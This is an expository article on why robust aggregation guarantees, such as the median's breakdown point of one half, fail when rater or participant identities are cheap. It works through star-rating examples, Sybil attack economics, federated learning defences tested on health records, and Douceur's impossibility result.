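# Why robust rating guarantees fail when rater identities are cheap

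## What the contamination fraction is and what it guarantees

Online marketplaces, app stores, review sites and directories of software agents publish scores computed from many ratings. Some of those ratings may be dishonest, since sellers praise themselves and rivals mark them down. Robust statistics, a field that dates from the 1960s, studies how to compute a score that a limited amount of bad data cannot move far. The simplest tool is the median, the middle value when the ratings are sorted. Results in the field usually guarantee that the error stays below some bound if bad ratings make up less than some share of the total. If bad ratings reach that share, the guarantee no longer applies, and a party that can open as many accounts as it likes can add enough bad ratings to reach it.

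### Identities, principals and the contamination fraction

A rater is anyone who submits a rating. The system that collects ratings usually observes only identities, which are the accounts, cryptographic keys or addresses that can submit them. A principal is the person or organisation that controls an identity, and one principal may control thousands of identities. Sybil identities are several identities that one principal presents as independent raters. The aggregate is the score that the system computes from all the ratings, such as their mean or median.

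Now take n honest ratings and k ratings that an adversary controls. The contamination fraction is the adversary's share of the total,

ε = k/(n + k),

and the honest fraction is the remainder, α = 1 − ε = n/(n + k). With 100 honest ratings and 25 fake ones, ε is 0.2 and α is 0.8. Both quantities count ratings, and the number of principals does not enter into either. Twenty-five conspirators with one account each produce the same ε as one person with twenty-five accounts. "Honest" is a modest word here too. It means that the rating comes from the population whose opinion the system is trying to measure; an honest rater may still be careless or wrong.

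The breakdown point of an aggregate is the smallest contamination fraction at which an adversary can move the aggregate arbitrarily far or, on a bounded scale such as 1 to 5, to the end of the scale. The idea goes back to Hodges in 1967, according to *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020). Hampel then generalised it, and Donoho and Huber gave finite-sample versions in 1983. When an adversary adds ratings to n honest ones, the same paper gives a breakdown point of 1/(n + 1) for the mean and 1/2 for the median. One added value x shifts the mean of n honest values by the distance from x to that mean, divided by n + 1. On an unbounded scale, x can be arbitrarily large, so one bad value among 101 can move the mean any distance.

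### Random contamination, replacement and addition

Statisticians use the word "contamination" for several kinds of attack, and a guarantee against one kind may not hold at the same strength against another.

In the model that Peter Huber proposed in 1964, each rating comes from the honest population with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution Q with probability ε. The adversary may choose any Q, but it must choose before it knows the honest ratings, and the bad ratings are independent draws from Q. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) ranks this as weaker than oblivious contamination, in which the adversary still commits in advance but may coordinate its bad data points. An adaptive adversary, which looks at the data first, is stronger than both. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, a 2019 survey by Diakonikolas and Kane, focuses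 on the adaptive case, in which the adversary inspects all n samples and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary values.

This kind of replacement describes an attacker who takes over honest people's accounts, bribes them to change their ratings, or edits the database. Someone who only opens new accounts can add ratings but can't delete anyone else's, so the definition that fits is the one in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025). It starts with a sample of good observations, adds arbitrary values, and defines ε as the share of added values in the enlarged sample. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) makes the same distinction between a Huber adversary, who can only add points, and a strong adversary, who can add and remove them. The owner of fake accounts falls between the two, able only to add ratings but usually able to read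 the published ones first. This extra knowledge doesn't help against the median, because the most damaging additions are at the end of the scale whatever the honest raters have said.

*Finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median* (2016) reports that some statisticians prefer the replacement version because they find it closer to contamination in practice. It also notes that a 2001 result by Zuo makes the two versions equivalent in a certain sense. The preference is reasonable for a laboratory instrument that misreads one measurement in twenty, but it hides the most important feature of fake accounts, which is that they add to the total number of ratings. The addition version lets the total grow with the attack and doesn't keep k below n, whereas replacement fixes the total, so an attacker who wants half the ratings has to take over half the honest accounts.

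Replacement is still the more powerful attack at the same ε. Adding k fake ratings to n honest ones has the same effect as collecting n + k honest ratings and replacing k of them at random, but an adversary who replaces ratings can choose which ones. *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2017) makes this point for distributions and concludes that the breakdown value is never higher under replacement than under addition. A guarantee that holds against replacement therefore also covers fake accounts, with some margin.

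### What the median guarantees

Put the n honest ratings in order and add k fake ratings, all of them higher than any honest one. There are now n + k ratings, and the median sits at position (n + k + 1)/2, counting from the bottom. (When n + k is even, the median is the average of the two positions on either side of that point, which changes nothing of substance.) The fakes all stand at the top. As long as k is smaller than n, the count from the bottom reaches the middle before it reaches the first fake, so the median is still a rating that an honest person gave. It is just a higher one than before. As a share of the honest ratings, its position is

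(n + k)/(2n) = 1/2 + k/(2n).

If the attacker adds low ratings instead, the median moves to the 1/2 − k/(2n) quantile of the honest ratings. Placing the fakes anywhere else shifts the median less, so every result the attacker can obtain lies between these two quantiles.

With 1,000 honest ratings, 50 fakes placed above all of them move the median from the 50th percentile of honest opinion to the 52.5th, 200 move it to the 60th, and 500 move it to the 75th. At k = n, when half of all ratings are fake, the median is the average of the highest honest rating and the lowest fake one, so on an unbounded scale the attacker can move it anywhere. The median's breakdown point is therefore 1/2.

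In terms of ε, an attacker who adds ratings can shift the median by at most ε/(2(1 − ε)). Oja (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, gives the corresponding range under replacement. If an attacker replaces s ratings, the median stays between the honest ratings s places below and s places above the middle, a shift of at most ε. At ε = 0.2, an adding attacker can reach the 62.5th percentile and a replacing attacker the 70th. Each replacement counts twice because it adds an extreme rating and removes an honest one from the other side.

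The guarantee is stated in quantiles of honest opinion, and how far the score can move in points depends on how closely honest raters agree near the middle. Suppose 51 people honestly give an item one star and 49 give it five. The median is 1. If an attacker adds three fives, there are 103 ratings, the middle one is the 52nd, and the median is 5. The attacker controls under 3% of the ratings and has moved the score across the whole scale, which the quantile formula allows. Any bound in points therefore needs an assumption about how honest ratings are distributed.

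The usual assumption is a bell curve. For honest values from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, state that with probability at least 95% the median lies within

√(2.1π) · (1.36/√n + ε)

of the true centre under Huber contamination, where n now counts all the observations, provided that 1/√n + ε is small enough. The factor in front is about 2.57. At n = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, and taking the constants at face value, the bound is about 0.16 standard deviations: 0.035 from sampling noise and 0.128 from contamination. A hundred times as many ratings at the same ε would shrink the noise to 0.0035 and leave the 0.128 where it was. No cleverer rule removes this remainder. Diakonikolas and Kane show that any estimator of a normal mean must have an error at least proportional to ε, even against Huber's comparatively weak adversary,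 because the adversary can choose its noise so that two populations with slightly different centres yield identical data.

If a system weights some ratings more than others, the contamination fraction is the corrupted ratings' share of the total weight. *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics* (2026) states the standard result that a weighted median stays bounded as long as the corrupted observations carry less than half of that weight.

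### A hundred honest ratings on a scale of 1 to 5

Star ratings are bounded and coarse, and both properties change the analysis. Suppose there are 100 honest ratings, made up of 10 ones, 10 twos, 20 threes, 40 fours and 20 fives. Their mean is 3.5 and their median is 4. An attacker then adds k ratings.

Adding 20 ones brings the total to 120 ratings. In ascending order, these begin with 30 ones, 10 twos and 20 threes, so the 60th rating is a three and the 61st is a four. The median is therefore 3.5, and the mean is 370/120, or about 3.08. Adding 40 ones instead lowers the median to 3. Adding 81 lowers it to 1, because 91 of the 181 ratings are then ones and the median is the 91st.

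| Fake ratings (k) | ε | Mean, fakes all 1 | Median, fakes all 1 | Mean, fakes all 5 | Median, fakes all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.50 | 4 | 3.50 | 4 |
| 20 | 16.7% | 3.08 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4 |
| 40 | 28.6% | 2.79 | 3 | 3.93 | 4 |
| 59 | 37.1% | 2.57 | 3 | 4.06 | 4 |
| 61 | 37.9% | 2.55 | 2 | 4.07 | 5 |
| 81 | 44.8% | 2.38 | 1 | 4.17 | 5 |
| 100 | 50.0% | 2.25 | 1 | 4.25 | 5 |

With up to 19 fake ratings of 1, the median does not move, while the mean has already fallen by 0.40. From 21 to 59 fakes, the median stays at 3. Between 59 and 81, it drops from 3 to 1, while the mean falls from 2.57 to 2.38. On a bounded scale, then, the median withstands a small minority of fakes better than the mean does, but it collapses sooner once there are nearly as many fake ratings as real ones. The bounded scale limits how far each fake rating can pull the mean, much as using the median limits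 the effect of extreme values in unbounded data.

The collapse also comes before ε reaches 1/2. Ten honest raters had already given one star, so the attacker only had to push the median into the lowest tenth of the honest ratings, not past all of them. If a share b of the n honest ratings already sits at the attacker's end of the scale, the attacker needs slightly more than n(1 − 2b) fakes to bring the median there. Raising the median to five stars takes fewer fakes in this example because 20 people honestly gave five stars, so 61 fake fives suffice, an ε of 38%. If 40% of honest buyers give a product five stars, 21 fakes per hundred honest ratings are enough, or about 17% of the total. The median's breakdown point is at most one half, and for a real set of star ratings it may be well below that.

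The mean, by contrast, never reaches the end of the scale. Nine hundred fake ratings would leave it at 1.25. Its breakdown point on a bounded scale is therefore 1, the best possible value, even though five fake ratings lower it by more than a tenth of a point.

### The share needed for a shift of a given size

An operator evidently needs more than a single breakdown point here, because whether the mean or the median is more robust depends on how large a shift would do harm. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, object that the classical breakdown point covers only the most extreme outcome. They define a threshold breakdown point, the smallest fraction of observations an adversary must change to shift an estimate by η. They also define the inverse, m-sensitivity, which is the largest shift an adversary can force by changing m of the n observations. Their definitions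 count replaced observations, but the same question applies to added ones. In the example above, an attacker who wants to lower the score by a tenth of a point must add 5 fake ratings against the mean and 20 against the median. Lowering it by a full point takes 67 against the mean and only 21 against the median.

For rankings, we need the whole curve, because an adversary can't push a ranking arbitrarily far and can at most reverse it. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the breakdown function, which gives, for each distance δ, the smallest contamination that moves the result by at least δ. The paper measures contamination as the share of the vote distribution that the adversary shifts, which is closer to replacing votes than to adding them. It measures distance as the share of all item pairs that the two rankings put in opposite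 order.

Their main case is the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that disagrees with the submitted rankings on as few pairs as possible in total. It is a kind of median for rankings, but it does not always share the median's robustness. In one of their examples, with four items, an attack on less than 5% of the distribution reverses more than half of the pairs. The outcome depends heavily on how much the honest voters agree. When they are nearly indifferent among all the orders, a slight push turns the consensus into its own reverse, and when they nearly all submit the same ranking, the attacker needs a large share. An intermediate case, where the voters split over two rankings that differ only in one adjacent pair, is particularly relevant to fake reviews. Large shifts then require a large share, but Goibert and colleagues observe that a small share lets an attacker put an item above its closest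 alternatives. They propose letting the consensus contain ties, so that near-equal items share a place and a small attack has no order to reverse.

*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) extends the breakdown function to networks without a central server, where autonomous agents each hold a ranking and reach a common one by averaging with their neighbours. The paper uses the function to examine how two voting rules that require less computation behave when some nodes are corrupt. Borda orders items by average rank, and Copeland orders them by pairwise majority wins minus losses.

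### Why one half is the limit

No other formula can exceed the median's ceiling of 1/2. Suppose a system holds 200 ratings, 100 ones and 100 fives, and its operator knows that half are fake. The honest raters may have given the ones and the attacker the fives, or the reverse. The data are identical in both cases, so any rule that computes one score from the ratings must return the same score in both. A score of 1 or 5 could be wrong by 4 points, the full width of the scale. The safest score is 3, which is wrong by 2 points either way, but a rule that ignored the ratings and always returned 3 would have the same worst case.

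Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, make the argument in general terms. When the honest fraction α is 1/2, the fake data may have exactly the same distribution as the real data except for a large shift, and then no procedure can tell which half is real. They instead return a short list of candidate answers. Oja gives an algebraic version for translation-equivariant estimators, which move by c whenever all the data move by c. Shifting only the first half of a sample up by c gives one new sample, and shifting only the second half down by c gives another. These two samples differ by a uniform shift of c, so their estimates must also differ by c. As c grows, at least one estimate must move arbitrarily far from the original, even though half of the data in each sample is unchanged. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, prove in general that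 no translation-equivariant estimator of location has a breakdown point above 1/2, a limit the median attains.

One apparent way around the theorem is to give up equivariance. Davies and Gather point out that knowing the range of possible values in advance is enough to construct an estimator with a breakdown point of 1, and every star scale supplies that knowledge. But under the usual definition, a rule that always returns 3 also has a breakdown point of 1, as does the mean on a scale of 1 to 5, so the breakdown point no longer measures anything useful. One of several repairs that Oja discusses counts a rule as broken once the set of values an adversary can produce no longer depends on the honest data. Applied to added ratings, this criterion gives a sensible result for the median, which breaks down as soon as the fake ratings outnumber the honest ones, because the attacker can then make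 it any value on the scale. The mean does not break down in this sense, but only because the honest ratings keep some influence on it, in proportion to α.

The other exception is when the honest data have structure. Davies and Gather mention a signal that lies very close to a straight line, which a suitable procedure might find even if 99% of the data were noise. This works when the noise isn't designed to resemble the signal. But a principal with many accounts can make its ratings agree with each other as closely as honest ratings do, and then the argument from 100 ones and 100 fives applies again.

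### Many scores at once

Many systems rate on several criteria, such as speed, accuracy and price, and the obvious method is to take the median of each separately. In their survey, Diakonikolas and Kane explain why this gets worse as the number of criteria d grows. Each median is off by an amount of order ε, but the errors accumulate, and the straight-line distance between the estimate and the truth can reach the order of ε√d. With 100 criteria, that is ten times the error for one. The Tukey median, another generalisation of the median, keeps the distance at order ε for normal data, but computing it is intractable in general. Removing suspicious ratings one by one does not solve the problem either, because in high dimensions an attacker can choose fakes that each look ordinary but together move the mean a long way. Since 2016, starting with work by two groups, researchers have developed algorithms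 that run in reasonable time and whose error depends on ε and not on d. These algorithms greatly improve accuracy below the threshold but do not raise it, and the survey's contamination model assumes ε < 1/2.

### Estimating without knowing ε

The operator of a rating system does not know ε. The median can be computed without it, but many more elaborate algorithms require an upper bound on ε as an input and may return anything if the true value is higher. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a simple solution. The operator runs the algorithm at many assumed levels of corruption and draws a ball around each answer, with a radius equal to the error the algorithm guarantees at that level. Every ball for a level at or above the true one contains the true value. The operator then finds the smallest assumed level for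 which its ball and all the balls for higher levels share a common point, and returns such a point. That level cannot exceed the true one, so the returned point and the true value both lie in the ball for the true level and are at most two radii apart. Not knowing ε therefore increases the error bound by a factor of 2, or 3 in a variant that is easier to compute, plus a small loss from testing only finitely many levels.

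Reporting a margin of error is much harder than reporting a score. Luo and Gao observe that nobody can identify ε from the data, because the fake ratings may have any distribution, including that of the honest ones. If ε is unknown, a valid interval therefore has to allow for contamination that may not exist. For normal data, they prove that the shortest possible length is of order 1/√n + ε when ε is known and 1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)) when it is not. Even if every rating is honest, halving the margin takes four times as many ratings when ε is known, but when it is unknown the operator has to raise the number of ratings to the fourth power, from 100 to 100 million. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) finds that not knowing ε also makes intervals significantly longer for yes-or-no ratings, even with no bad data. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive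 Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, extend the result to many dimensions and give evidence that no efficient algorithm in a broad class can achieve the shortest valid margins there.

All of these methods still assume an upper bound on ε. Luo and Gao set it at 0.05 for their main result, as do Diakonikolas and colleagues. Jain and colleagues assume that ε is below the breakdown point of the algorithm they start from, which is itself below 1/2. No one can confirm from the ratings alone that the assumption holds. If an item has 60 ratings of 1 and 40 of 5, the fakes could be the 5s, which makes ε = 0.4, or the 1s, which makes ε = 0.6. The median is 1 in both cases, but in the second the attacker chose that score.

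## How cheap identities defeat the guarantee

Nobody can read ε off the ratings, but we can work out what an attacker would have to pay to raise it. The calculation rests on four premises:

1. A robust rule guarantees a bounded error only if the attacker's share of all ratings, ε, is below some threshold t. For the median, t is 1/2.
2. With n honest ratings and k fake ones, ε = k/(n + k).
3. An attacker with a budget B who pays c for each identity can add k = B/c ratings.
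4. In an open system, c is close to zero and nothing limits k.

Substituting B/c for k gives

ε = B/(B + nc).

When c is close to zero, even a small budget brings ε close to 1, so the attacker can pass any threshold below 1. Reaching the threshold t takes n·t/(1 − t) fake ratings and costs nc·t/(1 − t). For the median, t/(1 − t) equals 1, so the attack costs nc. This is the outnumbering cost, the price of as many ratings as the honest raters have given. A hypothetical rule that withstood 99% fake ratings would raise the cost of the attack to 99nc, which is still less than $10 with 1,000 honest raters and identities at a hundredth of a cent each.

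The theorem about the median is still true, but it applies only when ε is below 1/2, so it doesn't cover a system in which ε is 0.98. An operator who advertises a score as robust to 49% bad ratings describes the formula correctly but tells users very little about the system, because the formula doesn't limit how many accounts one person can open.

The price c is what an attacker pays to get one more rating counted, including opening the account, passing any checks, and submitting the rating. In many systems, the attacker's own equipment is the only limit. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (Mohaisen and Kim, 2013) lists bandwidth, memory and computing power as the limits on the number of fake identities in peer-to-peer networks, and adds that ordinary hardware is enough to do substantial harm to large systems. For online marketplaces, *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors*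 (Zhang, 2012) notes that users can open new accounts freely and that verifying every trader in a large market is infeasible. Accounts can also be reused, so an attacker who pays $1,000 for a thousand accounts and uses them on a hundred items pays $10 per item.

### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose 1,000 people have honestly rated an item and an attacker has $500 to spend.

| Price per identity (c) | Fake ratings for $500 | ε | Where the attacker can move the median | Outnumbering cost (nc) |
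|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50 | 4.8% | 52.5th percentile of honest opinion | $10,000 |
| $1 | 500 | 33.3% | 75th percentile | $1,000 |
| $0.01 | 50,000 | 98.0% | anywhere | $10 |

The honest raters, the attacker's budget and the formula are the same in every row. Only the price of an account differs, and it determines whether the attacker can shift the rating slightly or control it.

The condition ε < 1/2 is equivalent to B < nc, which makes it an economic assumption about how much attackers will spend (B), how many honest people rate the item (n), and what an identity costs (c). With 1,000 honest raters and identities at $10 each, an operator who relies on the median is betting that nobody will spend $10,000 to attack this item, or just $10 if identities cost one cent.

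On a star scale, the attacker may need to spend less than nc. If 40% of the 1,000 honest raters gave five stars, the attacker can raise the median to five with about 200 fake ratings, which cost about $2 at a cent per identity.

### Honest raters also grow in number

A successful platform also gains honest raters, and the cost of outnumbering them rises in proportion. If each identity costs a dollar, growth from 1,000 to 100,000 honest ratings raises that cost from $1,000 to $100,000, which may well deter most attackers. If each identity costs a cent, the same growth raises it from $10 to only $1,000.

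The relevant n is also much smaller than a platform's membership, because the attacker only has to outnumber the people who rate one item. Mohaisen and Kim put this group at no more than about 1% of users, even for very popular items. A platform with a million members would then have at most about 10,000 honest ratings on its most popular product. A product launched yesterday may have five, and matching them at a cent per identity costs five cents. Honest ratings also accumulate over months, while an attacker who already has enough accounts can count those ratings and add a larger number in an afternoon.

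Growth in honest ratings therefore protects well-established items on platforms where an identity costs real money. An operator might charge for accounts to get this protection, but honest raters have to pay too. If a platform doubles its fee from $1 to $2 and 60% of the 1,000 honest raters leave, the cost of outnumbering those who remain is $800, down from $1,000 before the increase.

### Operators can detect fake accounts

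Most large platforms try to remove fake accounts, and the formula can take this into account. If a detector removes a share d of the fakes and mistakenly removes a share h of the honest ratings, the attacker has to start with enough fakes for the survivors to match the remaining honest ratings. The outnumbering cost becomes

nc · (1 − h)/(1 − d).

A detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly removes 5% of honest ratings multiplies the attacker's cost by 9.5, and one that catches 99% with the same false alarms multiplies it by 95. With 1,000 honest ratings and identities at a cent each, the attack costs $95 or $950 instead of $10. As long as the catch rate stays fixed, detection raises the cost of an attack but does not limit k. It would limit k if the share of fakes caught rose with their number, so that only a limited number survived however many the attacker opened. This might happen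 because large groups of accounts leave more traces.

A catch rate measured on last year's attackers is also a poor guide to how well a detector will catch attackers who have studied it. Mohaisen and Kim describe several checks that became less effective as attackers adapted. Requiring accounts to come from different internet addresses doesn't stop someone who controls a network of hijacked computers, and attackers can get other people to solve puzzles meant to block bots. Other methods look for fakes in a social network, assuming that fake accounts have few links to real people. These methods work only while the attacker has few such links, so their protection depends on how hard the links are to get. Mohaisen and Kim find that only a central authority that certifies identities can potentially eliminate the attack.

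Zhang tested detection on ratings directly, in a simulated marketplace. He exposed four published trust models to six kinds of unfair rating, three of which used Sybil identities. The models either filter out suspicious ratings or give them less weight. None of the four withstood all six attacks, but most combinations that first gave suspicious ratings less weight and then filtered them did. This is evidence that combining methods helps against known attacks, but all six were fixed strategies, and none was adapted to the combined defence.

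### Attackers may lack a motive

The argument above shows only that an attack is affordable. A profit-seeking attacker also needs to gain more than the attack costs, and many scores are not worth manipulating. Most people have no interest in faking reviews.

The relevant gain is the largest that any single principal could obtain, even if everyone else is indifferent. If outnumbering the other raters costs $10, one extra sale may cover it, and every seller on the platform has a reason to want that sale. Zhang mentions a case in which three men repeatedly gave each other positive ratings and later sold a fake painting for a very high price. The gain also grows with buyers' trust in the score, so an operator who persuades them that the score resists manipulation increases the reward for manipulating it.

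So the objection succeeds for scores that nobody acts on, such as a list of favourite walks shared among friends, and for any score where outnumbering the honest raters would cost more than the most interested party could gain. In the second case, the protection comes from the price of identities. The objection doesn't cover people who attack from spite, because potential profit doesn't limit what they will spend.

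### A cautious designer can assume a larger ε

If the true share of fake ratings is unknown, a designer could assume the worst and choose a rule that withstands 40% or even 49%. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) works out the downside of this choice in federated learning, where many participants train one model together without sharing their data. Each trains on its own data and sends the resulting changes, called an update, to a server that combines all the updates. Robust rules protect the combined result from bad updates much as they protect a score from bad ratings. Of N participants, f are attackers, and the designer chooses a rule that withstands f̂ attackers.

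Too low a guess can be disastrous. The trimmed mean, for example, drops the f̂ largest and f̂ smallest values and averages the rest. If f̂ + 1 attackers submit enormous values, one of them survives the trimming and can move the average any distance. Too high a guess costs accuracy. Chen and colleagues measure the worst-case squared error relative to the variance among honest updates, and prove that no rule built to withstand f̂ attackers can guarantee a ratio below

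f̂/(N − f − f̂).

They also construct a rule that comes within a constant factor of this limit. With 100 participants and no actual attackers, the limit is 0.11 for a designer who prepares for 10 attackers, 0.67 for one who prepares for 40, and 0.96 for one who prepares for 49.

In practice, the loss in accuracy depends heavily on the rule. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) trained models on three medical datasets, each divided among four or six real hospitals or regions. The defences were set to guard against one attacker, but every participant was honest. On images of skin lesions, plain averaging reached a balanced accuracy of 49.6%, the median 44.3%, and Krum, which keeps only the single update closest to its neighbours, 23.2%. On heart-disease records, the median did slightly better than averaging. Centred clipping, which limits how far any one update can pull the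 result, lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points on two datasets and improved it on the third.

A designer who picks the rule well can therefore be cautious without losing much, but can't assume a share of 1/2 or more, a case that Chen and colleagues exclude from the start. Caution also adds little to an attacker's costs when identities are cheap. With 1,000 honest ratings and a price of one cent per fake, exceeding an assumed ε of 0.2 takes about 250 fakes, or $2.50, and exceeding 0.49 takes 961, or $9.61. A larger assumed ε does give protection where something outside the formula limits the number of attackers. For example, in a consortium of six known hospitals, a designer who prepares for two bad ones doesn't have to worry that forty more will join overnight.

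### A controlled test on health records

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested the same arithmetic in model training, where they could set the share of Sybil identities exactly. They divided the records of 546,028 hospital admissions, about 2% of which ended in death, among ten simulated hospitals of very different sizes. The hospitals jointly trained a small neural network to predict which patients would die in hospital. Sybil participants joined in the tenth of 50 training rounds. There were two, five, ten or fifteen of them, making up 17%, 33%, 50% or 60% of all participants.

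The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 0.874.

In the simplest attack, every Sybil submitted the same random update and claimed an average amount of data. Plain averaging fell to 0.826 with 17% Sybils and to 0.568 with 33%, barely better than guessing. The median still scored 0.892 at 33%, higher than averaging scored without any attack, because it also damped a slow drift that hurt averaging in some runs. At 50% and 60%, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all failed. With ten Sybils, the median produced a model that gave every patient the same risk. The trimmed mean and Krum failed even though the researchers had set them for the true number of Sybils, as far as each rule could accept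 it, so knowing ε exactly does not help once ε reaches the threshold.

Another attack used Sybils that were much harder to recognise. They trained on real records with the outcomes reversed, so that deaths counted as survivals. Averaged over three runs, the AUC was as follows:

| Defence | 5 Sybils (33%) | 10 Sybils (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
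| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| Limiting the size of updates | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| Similarity-based defence | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Identity gate | 0.872 | 0.873 |

An AUC of 0.113 is worse than chance and means that the model ranks patients almost exactly backwards. Krum was the best of the three robust rules when Sybils made up 33% of participants, but the worst at 50%. A rule that selects for agreement is likely to favor the Sybils when they make up half of the participants and agree with each other.

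The similarity-based defence, FoolsGold, gives little weight to participants whose updates resemble each other too closely over time, on the assumption that one principal's Sybils will behave alike. Against identical Sybils it held the AUC at 0.888 even when they made up 60% of the participants, an apparent exception to the limit of one half. But when the Sybils varied their updates so that they resembled each other less than the honest hospitals did, FoolsGold treated the honest hospitals as the suspicious group. With only 33% Sybils, the Sybils had all the weight by round 26, and the AUC fell to 0.464. FoolsGold had replaced the assumption of an honest majority with one about the attacker's behaviour, which the attacker could change. It may still be useful against careless attackers, but its success at 60% does not guarantee that it will withstand others.

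The identity gate limits k without changing the combining rule. A trusted issuer, such as a licensing board or health ministry, signs a credential for each real hospital, and a registry on a blockchain accepts updates only from credential holders. In the tests, Sybils tried to register updates 15,785 times, and the registry rejected every attempt. The AUC stayed close to its attack-free value whether Sybils made up 17% or 60% of those trying to take part. Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows from the design and that the experiment mainly confirms that the software enforces the rule. They also note that ordinary digital certificates from the same issuer would exclude Sybils just as well, and that the blockchain adds a record that every member can check.

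The gate did not protect against genuine hospitals that misbehaved. When the largest hospital trained on reversed outcomes, the gate with plain averaging had a mean AUC of 0.746 over three runs, one of which ended at 0.480. When the two largest hospitals did so, the mean was 0.411. Replacing the averaging with the median restored the AUC to 0.894 with one such hospital and 0.893 with two. The median's guarantee covers these cases because one or two bad hospitals among ten are a minority, and the gate keeps their share that small.

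All of this depends on the issuer being honest and its signing key remaining secret. The gate raises c in the formula from the cost of generating a key to the cost of deceiving or corrupting the issuer. In the experiment, the ten hospitals were divisions of a single hospital system's records, each condition ran only three to five times, and none of the attacks was optimised to do the most damage. These limits can't explain the differences around the 50% mark, which are far too large, but the small differences among the robust rules below that mark may be noise.

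### Other tests near and beyond one half

Deshmukh (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, adapts and extends an earlier table of the largest share of attackers each defence can tolerate. For 16 of its 22 entries, the figure is 50%. This is too high for Bulyan, which requires more than four times as many participants as attackers and so tolerates less than 25%. The other six entries are listed as having "no limit". One of them, FoolsGold, failed at 33% in the health-records experiment. Three others test updates on clean data held by the server, so they rely on information that the attacker doesn't control.

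More recent defences weaken as the honest majority shrinks. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) tests CRAFT, which weights each participant by its distance from a core formed by the majority. When 32% of participants were attackers, their combined influence on the result was 0.029%. It rose to 0.62% at 40% attackers and 1.36% at 44%, as some of them began to fall inside the majority's region. The influence stayed small, but no test had attackers make up half the participants or more, and CRAFT's design assumes an honest majority.

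In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) tested several rules with exactly half of the ten participants malicious. The task was recognising handwritten digits, where guessing is right 10% of the time. The median reached 98.4% accuracy without an attack, but fell to 41% when the attackers trained on wrong labels and to 10% when they reversed the direction of their updates. Krum did better than its theory guarantees, reaching 97.5% against reversed updates, but only 49% against wrong labels. The attackers acted independently, which probably helped Krum, whereas a single principal can coordinate all its identities. The researchers' own method scored above 98% against every attack because its server holds trusted data and keeps only the updates that perform well on them. They argue that it needs just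 one honest participant besides the server, though they did not test it with more than half of the participants malicious.

A share above one half doesn't require many identities if the system weights them unequally. In Malkani's skin-lesion dataset, one hospital held 53.4% of the training images, so when updates were weighted by the amount of data, the weighted median returned that hospital's update even when everyone was honest. Malkani then made that hospital malicious and compared the result with a run that included only the five honest hospitals. The attack lowered accuracy by 25.1 points with the weighted median and by 3.8 with the unweighted one. Malkani assumes that hospitals report their amounts of data truthfully. A participant that can claim any amount could obtain a majority of the weight with a single account.

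## What no rule can do if it treats all identities alike

The defences that worked reliably when half of the participants were attackers used something the attackers could not fake, such as clean data on the server or a credential from a trusted issuer. An operator without such help has only the ratings and the accounts that submitted them. Several results from computer science and economics show why a better formula can't replace the missing information.

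### Imitating a second honest population

When half the ratings are ones and half are fives, a rule that uses only the ratings can't identify which half is honest. The same is true when the ratings within each half vary as they ordinarily would, with the honest half centred on 2 and the attacker's half centred on 4.

Choosing between the two crowds at random gives the right answer half the time, but an attacker with more accounts can lower that chance. If the attacker creates four fake crowds instead of one, the data contain five equally plausible groups, any of which could be the honest one. In at least one of those five cases, any random rule for choosing among the groups has at most a 1/5 chance of picking the honest one. With 1,000 honest raters and identities at a cent each, the 4,000 fake accounts cost $40.

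Operators also record when an account was opened, what else it rated and how its reviews are worded. These details help only if they are harder for an attacker to produce than for an honest rater. An attacker who keeps accounts for a year before using them and writes plausible reviews can reproduce these details along with the ratings. The attacker needs to know what an honest crowd looks like, but can usually learn this from the published ratings of similar items.

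### Asking accounts to prove that they are distinct

An operator could also require proof that different principals control the accounts. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) concludes that, under realistic conditions, strangers on a network can't provide such proof without a trusted authority.

His model consists of computers that communicate by broadcasting messages to everyone. Some follow the rules, and the faulty ones may do anything their resources allow. Every message arrives and nobody can block the network. Defence is therefore easier in the model than on the real internet, which makes a negative result stronger. An identity can be as simple as a code derived from a cryptographic key. Nobody else can forge it, but its owner can generate as many more as it wants.

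Without an authority, the only direct way to prove that two identities belong to different computers is to have them perform a task that one computer could not do alone. The tester can demand quick replies, ask each identity to store a large file that can't be compressed, or set each one a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants, rounded down. If a cheap phone must be able to pass the test, a rented cluster with 10,000 times its computing power can pass as 10,000 raters. The test limits each principal to one identity only under resource parity, the assumption that everyone has nearly the same resources.

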